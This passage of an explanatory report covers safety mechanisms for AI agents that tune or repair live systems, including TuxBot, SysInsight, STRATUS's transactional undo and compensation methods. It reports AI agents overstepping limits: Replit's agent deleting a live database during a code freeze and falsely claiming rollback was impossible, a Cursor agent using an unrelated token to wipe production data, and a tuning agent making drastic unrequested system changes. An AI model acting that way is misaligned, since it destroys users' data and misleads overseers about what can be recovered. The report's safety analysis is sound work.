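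Penalties and old records do not always keep a system within its limits. Zhan and colleagues also compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two other learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, while theirs stayed within the limit.

Running for 2,000 hours without a breach is good evidence against frequent breaches but not against rare ones. If breaches happened independently at a constant rate of one every four weeks, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The trial therefore can't rule out a controller that overheats a room several times a year.

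The vendor FLUIX AI (2026) announced in June that its system had controlled the cooling of the TenHats data center in Tennessee for several months, within limits set by the operators, and had caused no breaches of the service-level agreement. The announced saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 17 kW, is a modeled figure.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would save. The main figures in this section measure different things:

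| Source | Reported improvement | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | About 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy used by the chiller plant | Improved fixed rules, on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% | Energy used by the air-cooling units, relative to the servers' | Standard controllers, in other periods with similar server loads |

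In one of Zhan and colleagues' rooms, for example, the air-cooling units' average power fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers used more than 550 kW. A 21% improvement in that ratio therefore reduced the room's total electricity use by less than 1%.

Most published controllers have not reached an operating plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of energy control in data centers, mainly from their abstracts. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five used physical hardware or a production facility.

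## Linux settings tuned by a language model: TuxBot

BCOOLER had to learn from its own trials how some settings affect a cooling plant, because those settings had hardly varied in the old records. For widely used software such as Linux, much of the comparable knowledge is already in manuals, source code and online discussions, and language models have learned from such text. TuxBot, which Liargkovas and colleagues published in May 2026, uses language models to choose which settings to try on a running Linux server. The models propose changes, and separate software decides whether to apply them.

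### Permitted values that combine badly

TuxBot normally adjusts eight settings. Four control the scheduler, which decides what program runs on each processor core and for how long. Two set the lowest and highest processor speed, one limits how deeply an idle processor may sleep, and one controls how persistently Linux checks for network data.

Some of these settings must be chosen together. One scheduler setting is the period in which every waiting program should get a turn, and another is the minimum length of a turn. With a period of 24 ms and a minimum turn of 3 ms, eight programs sharing a core can each get a turn within the period. If a tuner raises the minimum to 30 ms, a single turn is longer than the period, but Linux still accepts both values.

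Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Suppose a server can process 100,000 requests a second and receives 80,000. Capping the processors at 85% of full speed cuts its capacity to about 85,000, which is still enough. Shortening each program's turn on the processor until switching between programs takes 15% of processor time also cuts capacity to about 85,000. With both changes, capacity falls to 0.85 × 0.85 × 100,000 = 72,250, and the queue grows by 7,750 requests every second.

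After 25 seconds, about 194,000 requests are waiting. If the tuner restores the original settings, the server has spare capacity for 20,000 requests a second and needs almost ten seconds to clear the queue. Latency stays high during that time, so a tuner that scores settings on the next five seconds would wrongly rate the original ones as bad.

In the Memcached experiment from the first section, the conventional optimiser raised latency from 1.43 ms to 64–68 ms. Latency recovered, and then the optimiser made the same mistake again. It worked only with numbers and scores, and had no information about what the settings do.

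### How TuxBot chooses a change

TuxBot repeats these steps about every five seconds:

1. It measures the application and the machine, including p99 latency and power use if they are available.
2. It writes a prompt with the goal, the current settings, a description and permitted values for each, and the results of recent changes.
3. A small, fast language model proposes new values and gives a short reason.
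4. A validator checks the proposal.
5. If the proposal passes, TuxBot applies it and records the change.

In an example prompt from Liargkovas and colleagues, the goal is to minimize p99 latency while keeping processor power below 60 watts. In the prompt's history, latency was about 25% lower when idle processors could enter only the lightest sleep state. A language model can connect this result with the general fact that processors take longer to wake from deeper sleep. A conventional optimizer would need more trials to find the pattern.

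A larger, slower model reviews a longer history every few tens of seconds and revises the overall strategy. It takes 8 to 16 seconds to answer, and the fast model, which takes 1 to 2.6 seconds, keeps making adjustments in the meantime. On 11 of the test workloads, the fast model alone improved performance after tuning by 25.4%, and the two together improved it by 87.2%. The slow model alone did about as well as the pair but cost $0.42 per session instead of $0.20.

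TuxBot also keeps a memory of earlier sessions. After the first five seconds of a new session, it finds the three past runs with the most similar measurements, and the slow model summarizes which settings helped and which caused trouble. In a test on three workloads that were not in the memory, using the memory raised the average improvement during tuning from 86.3% to 155.6%. Using only the single most similar run gave worse results than using no memory, because one poor match can misdirect the whole search. TuxBot therefore treats the summary as a hint, and new measurements can override it.

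### A list of approved changes instead of a command line

Liargkovas and colleagues also gave an agent a command line while it tuned a server running TPC-C, the database benchmark. The agent switched off processor cores and greatly raised the amount of changed data that Linux may keep in memory before writing it to disk. It also switched between system-wide tuning profiles and changed how Linux orders disk requests.

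Switching off cores reduces capacity immediately. Holding more unwritten data in memory can improve the results of a short test but cause a long pause later, when the system writes that data to disk. A tuning profile changes many settings in one command, so an operator can't reverse it reliably without a record of all of them.

Some agents need broad access to do their job. In *Towards Safe Agentic AI Performance Engineering* (2025), Williams, Craun and colleagues had ChatGPT diagnose a slow logging program, with a person copying its commands to the machine. ChatGPT found the cause in eight steps, six of which required administrator rights. Williams and colleagues argue that such agents have the necessary knowledge but that operators can't yet trust them on production machines. One reason is that the tool descriptions given to agents usually omit how to stop a command that hangs or undo its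 effects.

A tuner needs much less access than an agent that diagnoses faults. TuxBot's validator lists the settings and the type of value each one accepts, such as a number within a range or a choice from a menu. It rejects any setting the operator hasn't approved for the session and any value that isn't permitted. If Linux refuses a change, the previous configuration stays in place. TuxBot restores the original settings when the session ends.

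In *StorageXTuner*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what such checks contribute to a language-model tuner for storage software, which they ran in a sandbox. When the model had only a general description of the task, 56% of its attempts were invalid, for example because they included an option that didn't exist. More information and feedback from earlier trials reduced this to 10%, and validation eliminated the rest. Adding validation hardly changed throughput, because the checks remove only configurations that can't run.

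TuxBot's validator has the same limitation. Liargkovas and colleagues made every competing optimiser use it too, and some of them still caused delays of many seconds with permitted values. The validator prevents the kind of damage the command-line agent caused, but TuxBot depends on its language models to avoid bad combinations of approved settings.

### Results during and after the search

The tests covered 13 benchmark workloads, including several databases, a search engine and speech recognition. The goal was low p99 latency for ten and high throughput for the other three. Each run had 30 tuning windows of five seconds, followed by 20 windows in which TuxBot made no more changes. Liargkovas and colleagues repeated each test five times. The main comparison used eight settings, and a separate test on three workloads used up to 41.

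The strongest conventional competitor was MLOS, a tuning framework that uses Bayesian optimisation. In a hybrid, TuxBot-Trim, the language models spent ten windows narrowing the search before MLOS took over. The table shows the average improvement over Linux's default settings. For latency, an improvement of 100% means p99 latency halved.

| Tuner | All 13 workloads, during / after tuning | 11 workloads, during / after tuning | Bad windows, 11 workloads |
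|---|---|---|---|
| TuxBot | +59.4% / +72.5% | +73.2% / +87.2% | 16.9% |
| TuxBot-Trim | −30.6% / −26.1% | +26.9% / +63.9% | 29.7% |
| MLOS | −33.8% / −31.9% | +35.6% / +50.5% | 28.8% |

The 11 workloads exclude Memcached and the search engine Xapian because the other tuners did so badly on them that their results dominated the averages. On Xapian, MLOS raised p99 latency from about 50 ms to an average of 81 seconds in the final windows. The overload was self-sustaining and lasted until the end of the run. TuxBot reduced Xapian's latency to 39 ms.

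During tuning, TuxBot beat the default on nine of the 13 workloads and stayed within 5% of it on two. It did worse on Memcached, where average p99 latency rose from 1.5 to 1.7 ms, and on speech recognition, where throughput fell by 11%. After tuning, no workload was more than 5% worse than the default.

The average improvement depends heavily on two in-memory databases, Masstree and Silo, whose p99 latency fell by about 95%. The average for the other 11 workloads is only about 10% after tuning and 8% during it. Most operators would probably see results closer to these lower figures.

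A bad window is one in which the server performed worse than it would have with the default settings. In a typical run of 30 windows, TuxBot had about five bad ones, totaling 25 seconds, and MLOS had almost nine, totaling 43 seconds. A window that is 1% slower counts the same as one that is 100 times slower, and noise can make a harmless window count as bad. The measure also excludes Memcached and Xapian, where the difference in harm between the tuners was greatest.

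The comparison after tuning has another weakness because TuxBot kept its final settings for the last 20 windows while MLOS went on trying new ones. An operator could stop MLOS and keep its best configuration, which might narrow the gap. This difference doesn't affect the bad-window rates, which cover only the first 30 windows.

Knowing what the settings do seems to matter more when an agent tunes more of them. *An Expert in Residence* reports that an earlier agent from the same group outperformed Bayesian optimisation by 5% with one scheduler setting and by 7.1% with two. In the larger test of TuxBot on three workloads, MLOS performed 11% worse than the default while tuning 41 settings, whereas TuxBot performed 86% better.

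### Why a narrower search was not safer

In its ten windows, TuxBot-Trim's language models narrow the range of each setting and can fix unimportant settings at one value. This helped MLOS find better configurations. With 41 settings, TuxBot-Trim beat TuxBot after tuning, 203.9% to 155.9%. But it had a slightly higher share of bad windows than MLOS alone, and on Xapian its p99 latency averaged 7.5 seconds during tuning and 46 seconds afterwards.

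Narrowing each range separately can leave bad combinations in the search space. In the server example, a processor speed of 85% is safe with normal turns, and spending 15% of the time on switching is safe at full speed. A tuner that tests one change at a time would keep both values, and MLOS could then choose them together. To rule out that combination using ranges alone, the language model could limit the speed to at least 90% and switching to at most 10%, which leaves capacity for 81,000 requests a second. But this would also exclude safe configurations, such as a speed of 85% with normal turns.

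After the handover, MLOS chooses the remaining trials from numerical scores, without using the language models' explanations of how the settings interact. TuxBot uses its models throughout tuning, so it can detect that a queue is still clearing or avoid repeating a combination of settings that recently caused problems.

### Short tests with steady demand

TuxBot did not cause a collapse in any of the 65 runs in the main comparison. That is encouraging, but with a 4.5% chance of collapse per session, 65 independent sessions would still have about a 5% chance of including none. Each run lasted just over four minutes, so the tests also provide little evidence about problems that take longer to develop.

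Liargkovas and colleagues tested one application at a time on one type of machine. Most of the settings affect the whole machine, so on a shared server a change that helps one application could slow another. The team designed TuxBot for long-running services with steady demand, and say it is less suitable for sudden bursts or overloads that require a response within a second. If demand changes a lot, the operator needs to start a new session, with new trials.

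TuxBot can also work without the application's own latency figures, using only measurements of the machine. The average improvement after tuning was then 31.9% instead of 72.5%. The risk may be greater than this drop suggests, because a tuner without latency figures can't detect whether users are waiting longer.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models. A newer model won't necessarily do better. On three workloads, the improvement after tuning was 152.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and 216.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash's results varied more between runs. As Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues note in *Polymorph* (2026), Linux 6.6 replaced the scheduler that TuxBot tuned in its tests on version 5.15. Much of what a language model has read about the old scheduler's settings may not apply to the new one.

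Unlike SafeOpt, TuxBot has no theorem that limits the harm it can do, even under ideal assumptions. Its models output reasons for their choices but no estimate of the risk. If a permitted change slows the service, TuxBot relies on the same models to detect the problem and correct it.

### SysInsight: testing the advice before using it

*Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SysInsight, a language-model tuner for databases that tests general advice before relying on it. SysInsight analyzes the database's source code to find which functions each setting affects, and a language model suggests when to raise or lower the setting. SysInsight then tries configurations on benchmark workloads and turns the successful changes into rules.

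Under one rule, SysInsight increases the memory reserved for recently read data by 16% to 50% of the machine's total memory when MySQL spends more than 16% of its time in a function that looks for free memory. The rule has a confidence score of 0.87, meaning the change improved performance in 87% of the recorded cases where the tuner made it under those conditions. SysInsight updates the score after each new trial.

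In sessions of 20 trials with 44 MySQL settings, SysInsight recommended only one configuration worse than the default on TPC-C and one on Sysbench, another transaction benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared the total work done during the search with what the default would have done. SysInsight was 412.8% ahead on TPC-C and 24.2% ahead on Sysbench. On these two benchmarks, every other tuner they tested lost more from bad trials than it gained from good ones. On TPC-H, a benchmark of complex analytical queries, SysInsight gained 19.8%.

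SysInsight's rate of one bad trial in 20 is lower than TuxBot's 16.9% of windows, but the two aren't fairly comparable because SysInsight was measured against MySQL's default settings, which are easy to beat. Production databases often have better settings already, and Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains there. A harder baseline would probably also produce more bad trials. The total can also hide severe harm, because with a gain of 412.8%, even a trial that stopped the database completely would hardly change the result.

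SysInsight also moves part of the risk to a test system. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 configurations per workload in advance. When they derived the rules for tuning a workload, they excluded that workload's own configurations. These trials can perform badly without affecting users, but the rules are only useful if the live database responds the same way.

### Fewer trials on the live system

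Sometimes continuous tuning isn't worth the disruption. Sysman and colleagues extended TuxBot to choose hints that tell Linux how a program will read its files. Throughput rose by up to 77% on one workload, but every run ended with the same hint, which stops Linux from loading parts of a file before the program requests them. Without that hint, the gain was only 3%. Setting that hint permanently from the start worked as well as TuxBot or better, because TuxBot lost time trying the alternatives. But an operator would have to check each workload first, because the same hint could seriously slow programs that read files from beginning to end.

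Polymorph, the newer system that Sysman and colleagues propose, uses a language model only in advance, when an AI agent writes a policy with adjustable parameters and a simple program to tune them. For the page cache, the memory in which Linux keeps recently used file data, the tuning program changes one parameter at a time. It keeps a change only if performance beats a fresh measurement of the previous setting by more than 4% twice in a row. If performance falls below 95% of the best level seen, the program restores the best configuration.

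Sysman and colleagues found that Polymorph increased average throughput on 11 recorded workloads by 8.4% over Linux's default policy, compared with 4.2% for the best fixed alternative. These averages include the throughput lost to rejected trials but don't show how bad the worst trials were.

Polymorph's process scheduler makes no exploratory changes. Every two seconds, it measures how busy the processors are and how long programs run each time they wake up, then uses fixed thresholds to pick one of three prepared configurations. A wrong choice can still badly hurt performance. The configuration with long turns nearly doubled throughput for one set of computing jobs, but when a database shared the processors with such jobs, the same configuration raised the database's p99 latency from 18 ms to 4.4 seconds. In a test with changing workloads, Polymorph switched to a suitable configuration within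 2.5 seconds of each change.

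## Undoing an agent's repairs: STRATUS

The tuners described so far adjust working services, but a repair agent has to change a service that has failed. It often doesn't know the cause, so its attempts can easily make things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services without human help. If a repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system undoes it and can then try another.

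### Four agents and a severity score

STRATUS works with Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. An operator gives Kubernetes a description of what should be running, such as three copies of a program, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies until the system matches. Engineers call this description a deployment and each running copy a pod.

Four agents divide the work:

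- The detection agent monitors the system and identifies failures.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses repairs that made things worse.

STRATUS uses fixed program logic, not a language model, to choose which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can read information but can't change anything. After each repair, STRATUS checks whether the original alert has stopped, whether users' requests succeed and whether the components are healthy. It finishes only if all three checks pass.

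To compare the system before and after a repair, STRATUS uses a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × SLA violations + w₃ × unhealthy nodes.

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the level of service a provider has promised its customers, and a node is a machine. The weights can be any positive numbers. If alerts have a weight of 1 and SLA violations and unhealthy nodes each have a weight of 3, a system with six alerts, two SLA violations and one unhealthy node has a severity of 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. A complete outage has infinite severity.

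The score covers only the harm that monitoring detects. If a repair deletes a table that only the monthly billing job reads, severity may stay at 15 until the end of the month. If a repair switches off some alerts, severity falls. AdaptR4j had a similar problem when its latency figures improved because it was rejecting almost every request.

### Transactional No-Regression

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule Transactional No-Regression. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Each repair attempt is one transaction:

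1. STRATUS records the state of the system.
2. The mitigation agent runs at most K commands.
3. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The rule depends on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Exact undo.** Undoing a transaction restores the recorded state exactly.
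- **Bounded length.** No transaction has more than K commands.

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity is never above b between transactions. This is true at the start, when severity equals b. Suppose it is true at some later moment. Then one of three things happens next:

- An agent reads information. The system doesn't change, so severity is still at most b.
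- A transaction ends and STRATUS keeps the result. Severity is no higher than before the transaction, so it is still at most b.
- A transaction ends and STRATUS undoes it. The system returns to its earlier state, in which severity was at most b.

The statement stays true in every case, so it holds after any number of steps. The proof doesn't use the length limit, but without that limit a transaction could go on indefinitely while severity was high.

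An agent that did nothing would satisfy the guarantee without repairing anything. STRATUS also keeps changes that leave severity the same, so a transaction can replace one problem with another that is equally severe.

The proof assumes that only STRATUS's agents change the system. On a live system, traffic may rise or another machine may fail, and severity can then exceed b whatever the agents do. A change in traffic can also hide the harm done by a bad repair, as in Azure's index comparisons, and STRATUS then keeps the repair.

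The one-writer rule has a similar gap because it restricts only STRATUS's own agents. Suppose an engineer corrects a deployment while the mitigation agent is changing it. If STRATUS then restores the deployment's saved description, it erases the engineer's correction.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, tested what happens when several language-model agents write at once, using a programming task with a plan written by people. When the agents worked one at a time, they made no errors. Letting some work in parallel cut the time by about 40%, but agents overwrote each other's changes or relied on code that another agent had removed. A revised plan that accounted for these conflicts succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. STRATUS's stricter rule is slower but doesn't require predicting the conflicts.

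### Severity of 15, 24, 30 and 15 again

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs, including these three:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity that other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 12 → 9 |
| Stop a service, update it and restart it | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 15 → 11 |
| The same, but with a faulty program version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 → 15 |

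In the last row, the mitigation agent reduces the service to zero copies, switches it to the faulty version and starts three copies. Severity doubles to 30, so the undo agent restores the original state. The guarantee holds because the other agents never see a severity above 15.

Users, however, still experience everything that happens during the transaction. Suppose the service receives 100 requests a second and has no working copies for three minutes. All 18,000 requests in that time fail, including any that the damaged service could still have answered. A backlog may also keep severity above 15 for a while after the undo, or indefinitely if the overload sustains itself.

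A limit on severity during the transaction could end a bad attempt earlier, but the right limit would be hard to know in advance. A limit of 15 would also block the two successful repairs, which both raised severity before lowering it. A limit of 23 would allow both and stop the faulty one at 24. Where some of the old copies still work, a canary would be safer. The agent could start one copy of the new version and discover the fault while the old copies kept serving users.

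### Undoing changes in reverse order

Before each change, STRATUS saves a description of the affected part of the system to a stack. To undo a transaction, the undo agent takes the descriptions off the stack, newest first, and gives each one to Kubernetes, which changes the system to match. The undo agent follows this procedure mechanically, although Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo.

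The order of undoing matters when an agent changes the same thing twice. Suppose a service runs version A, and the agent switches it to B and then to C. The stack contains a record of A from before the first change and a record of B from before the second. Restoring the newest record first returns the service to B and then to A, its original version. Restoring the oldest first would leave the service on B, which the failed repair introduced.

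In an example from Chen and colleagues, the agent makes three changes between 14:10:19 and 14:12:45, and the undo agent reverses them between 14:15:41 and 14:16:01. The earliest change therefore affects the system for almost six minutes.

Saved Kubernetes descriptions don't cover everything a repair can change. A replacement pod starts without the data the old one held in memory. If version C has converted customer records to a new format, going back to version A doesn't convert them back, and A may not be able to read them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard in practice, especially for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

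### At most 20 commands, and none without an undo

STRATUS allows only actions that have a matching undo step. It converts some irreversible actions into reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It refuses others, such as deleting a Kubernetes namespace, which would also delete everything in it.

The agent must also issue simple commands one at a time. STRATUS blocks loops, chains of commands and interactive sessions, because software can check a single Kubernetes command much more easily than an arbitrary script. Where possible, the agent first uses Kubernetes' "dry run" option, which processes a command without saving its effects. These checks also stop commands that would make the system hang, which made up 10.5% of STRATUS's commands with the language model GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues warn that their rules may still miss some destructive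 actions.

The STRATUS paper sets K, the limit on commands, to 20 after testing how many steps the agents needed. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems in three steps and about 54% in ten, and allowing more than 15 steps made little difference. The test measured success rather than harm to users, so it doesn't show that 20 commands is a safe limit.

K limits the number of commands but not the time they take. In one set of tests, STRATUS averaged about 17.5 seconds per step, including the language model's response time. At that pace, 20 commands would take almost six minutes. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, so ten failed attempts of that length would take nearly an hour. Each attempt could end with severity back at 15, after users had spent several minutes with a worse service.

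### Repairs with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create faults in test versions of cloud services. The table shows the share of repair problems that each system solved. The comparison agents come with the benchmarks.

| Agent | Language model | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
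| Benchmark's agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Benchmark's agent | Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| Benchmark's agent | GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | Not reported |

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as the benchmark's agent with every model tested with both agents. It also took longer, averaging 13.5 minutes with GPT-4o on AIOpsLab, compared with less than four for the benchmark's agent.

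The ITBench result is weaker evidence than it looks. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected pods removed the fault because the benchmark's fault-injecting software didn't recognize the new pods. Chen and colleagues say that restarting pods may not work in real systems if the cause is a wrong setting or broken hardware, which a restart doesn't fix.

They also tested GPT-4o without parts of the undo-and-retry procedure:

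| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

STRATUS solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, so damage accumulated and the system became harder to repair.

Undo made no difference to the ITBench success rate. Restarting pods solved many of the benchmark's problems, and the agent could easily correct many of its own mistakes, such as switching a service to a version that doesn't exist. Success on ITBench also depends mainly on whether the alerts have stopped. A repair could therefore count as a success even if it left behind a wrong setting that caused no immediate alert, so the success rate would not reflect the full benefit of undo.

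With only one attempt, STRATUS solved two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. Chen and colleagues measured success, time, steps and cost, but not how high severity rose during these attempts.

The language models are also old. The GPT-4o version is from August 2024, and current models can probably repair more faults on the first attempt. That would reduce the need for undo, but it wouldn't make undo more accurate when an attempt fails.

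*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, lists STRATUS's results as benchmark evidence. The review found several reports of other language-model agents helping to operate live clouds, but all came from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them.

### Agents that deleted live data

Recent deletions by coding agents are a harder test of the assumption that actions can be undone exactly. These agents had access to live systems and took actions their users hadn't requested, though they weren't tuning or repairing a service under STRATUS's rules.

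In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

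Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that included database changes. The rollback was available, but Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Operators should check recovery options themselves, or have a conventional program run the undo, as STRATUS does. Replit later began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was improving its rollback system.

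An interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 is less clear. GeekWire summarizes a Financial Times report in which four unnamed people described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon therefore accepts that engineers were using an AI tool but disputes that AI was the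 cause.

The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can delete an environment only if someone has given it permission. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. It didn't explain in its statement what the agent did or how engineers restored the service, so the case provides little evidence about undoing an agent's actions.

A case from April 2026 is much better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting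 a storage volume. It searched for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request, which wiped out the live database in nine seconds.

The backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway kept them with the volume. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped its customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some customers had no record of who the people arriving to collect cars were.

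Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company later recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists several narrower kinds of token, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

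Railway's website gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay makes deletions reversible, as STRATUS does by converting file deletions into moves, but the hosting company applies it, so it works for any agent or script.

Even a complete recovery isn't an exact undo. While Railway was recovering the database, PocketOS's customers were working from the old copy. Anything they entered there would be missing from the recovered version, so someone would have to merge the two.

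Recovery may also cover only one layer of a system. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), another Railway customer describes losing bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, but the reply marked as the solution explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, not commands run inside a database on it. The volume itself was intact. STRATUS's saved Kubernetes descriptions have the same limitation, because they can restore a database program but not the rows that a command deleted.

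In another case, reported by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one, and backups saved only some of the data.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Some actions affect people or systems outside the operator's control, and restoring a saved state cannot reverse those effects. A compensating action is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as refunding a payment.

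Suppose an agent tries to repair an online shop by raising the number of attempts per payment from one to three. The bank has processed some payments but is slow to confirm them, so the shop sends them again and charges 200 customers twice. The agent can restore the old setting with one command, but the extra charges remain. To compensate, the shop has to identify those charges in its records and refund each one. The refunds return the money, but they can't undo an overdraft fee that a customer has paid in the meantime.

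Retrying would have been safe if the payment request had been idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Mraz and colleagues recommend that outside systems let agents stage changes, check them and only then make them final. If a system doesn't allow this, the operator has to rely on compensation.

The standard method for undoing a multi-step job is the saga, which database researchers proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. This is harder with a language-model agent because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer can't write the recovery sequence in advance.

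Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the sequence from a log. When an agent tries to book a trip, for example, their software does the following:

1. It records every call the agent makes to an outside tool, with the inputs and results.
2. If a call fails and the problem seems temporary, it waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, it looks for an alternative tool.
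4. If there is none, it compensates for the completed calls, starting with the latest. If the car booking failed, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log.
5. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

On difficult test problems, this method was at least 1.5 to 8 times more efficient in time and language-model use than leaving recovery to a language model.

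The software has to identify "cancel flight" as the action that compensates for "book flight". It checks the tool's own description, then definitions supplied by the developer, and finally queries a language model, whose answer may be wrong. If it finds no compensating action, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues describe this as a simplification that may need more work. The assumption is dangerous for a deletion that can't be undone, because the software would skip the most harmful action in the log and report that rollback had succeeded. STRATUS's rule of refusing any action it has no way to undo is safer here.

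Other recent work tries to identify irreversible actions before an agent takes them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether software can roll them back, compensate for them or do neither, and argues that operators can know this before a task starts. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out which steps would reverse an action and blocks actions that are too hard to reverse. The system checks the proposed steps against its information about the current state, but doesn't fully simulate the state that would follow.

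Labels can be wrong as well. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way for tools to declare how reversible their actions are. It notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but warns against trusting labels from untrusted sources. In Railway's case, a single label for "delete volume" would have been wrong for either the website or the programming interface.

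Most agents have no such protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing outside effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still.

Rollback can also cause new harm if it resets the agent's memory along with the system. An agent that has forgotten making a payment may make it again. According to *Can You Undo It?*, a system called ACRFence addresses this by keeping a permanent record of irreversible actions and using it to restrict what the agent may retry. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses the related problem of repeated mistakes. Its agent can request a rollback if it gives a reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a note about what went wrong.

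## The AWS outage of October 2025: when removing the fault does not restore service

Undoing a harmful change works only if the service then recovers, and recovery can take much longer than the repair. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers repaired the original fault in less than three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for another 11 hours.

The fault arose between conventional programs that followed fixed rules. No learning agent was involved, and nobody was trying out a setting. But a tuning agent can make the same mistakes as these programs, and a bad trial can set off the same kind of overload.

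### A check that was out of date by the time it mattered

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic among DynamoDB's load balancers. Three Enactors, each in a separate location in case one fails, apply the plans.

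Late on October 19, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
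4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's DNS record became empty.

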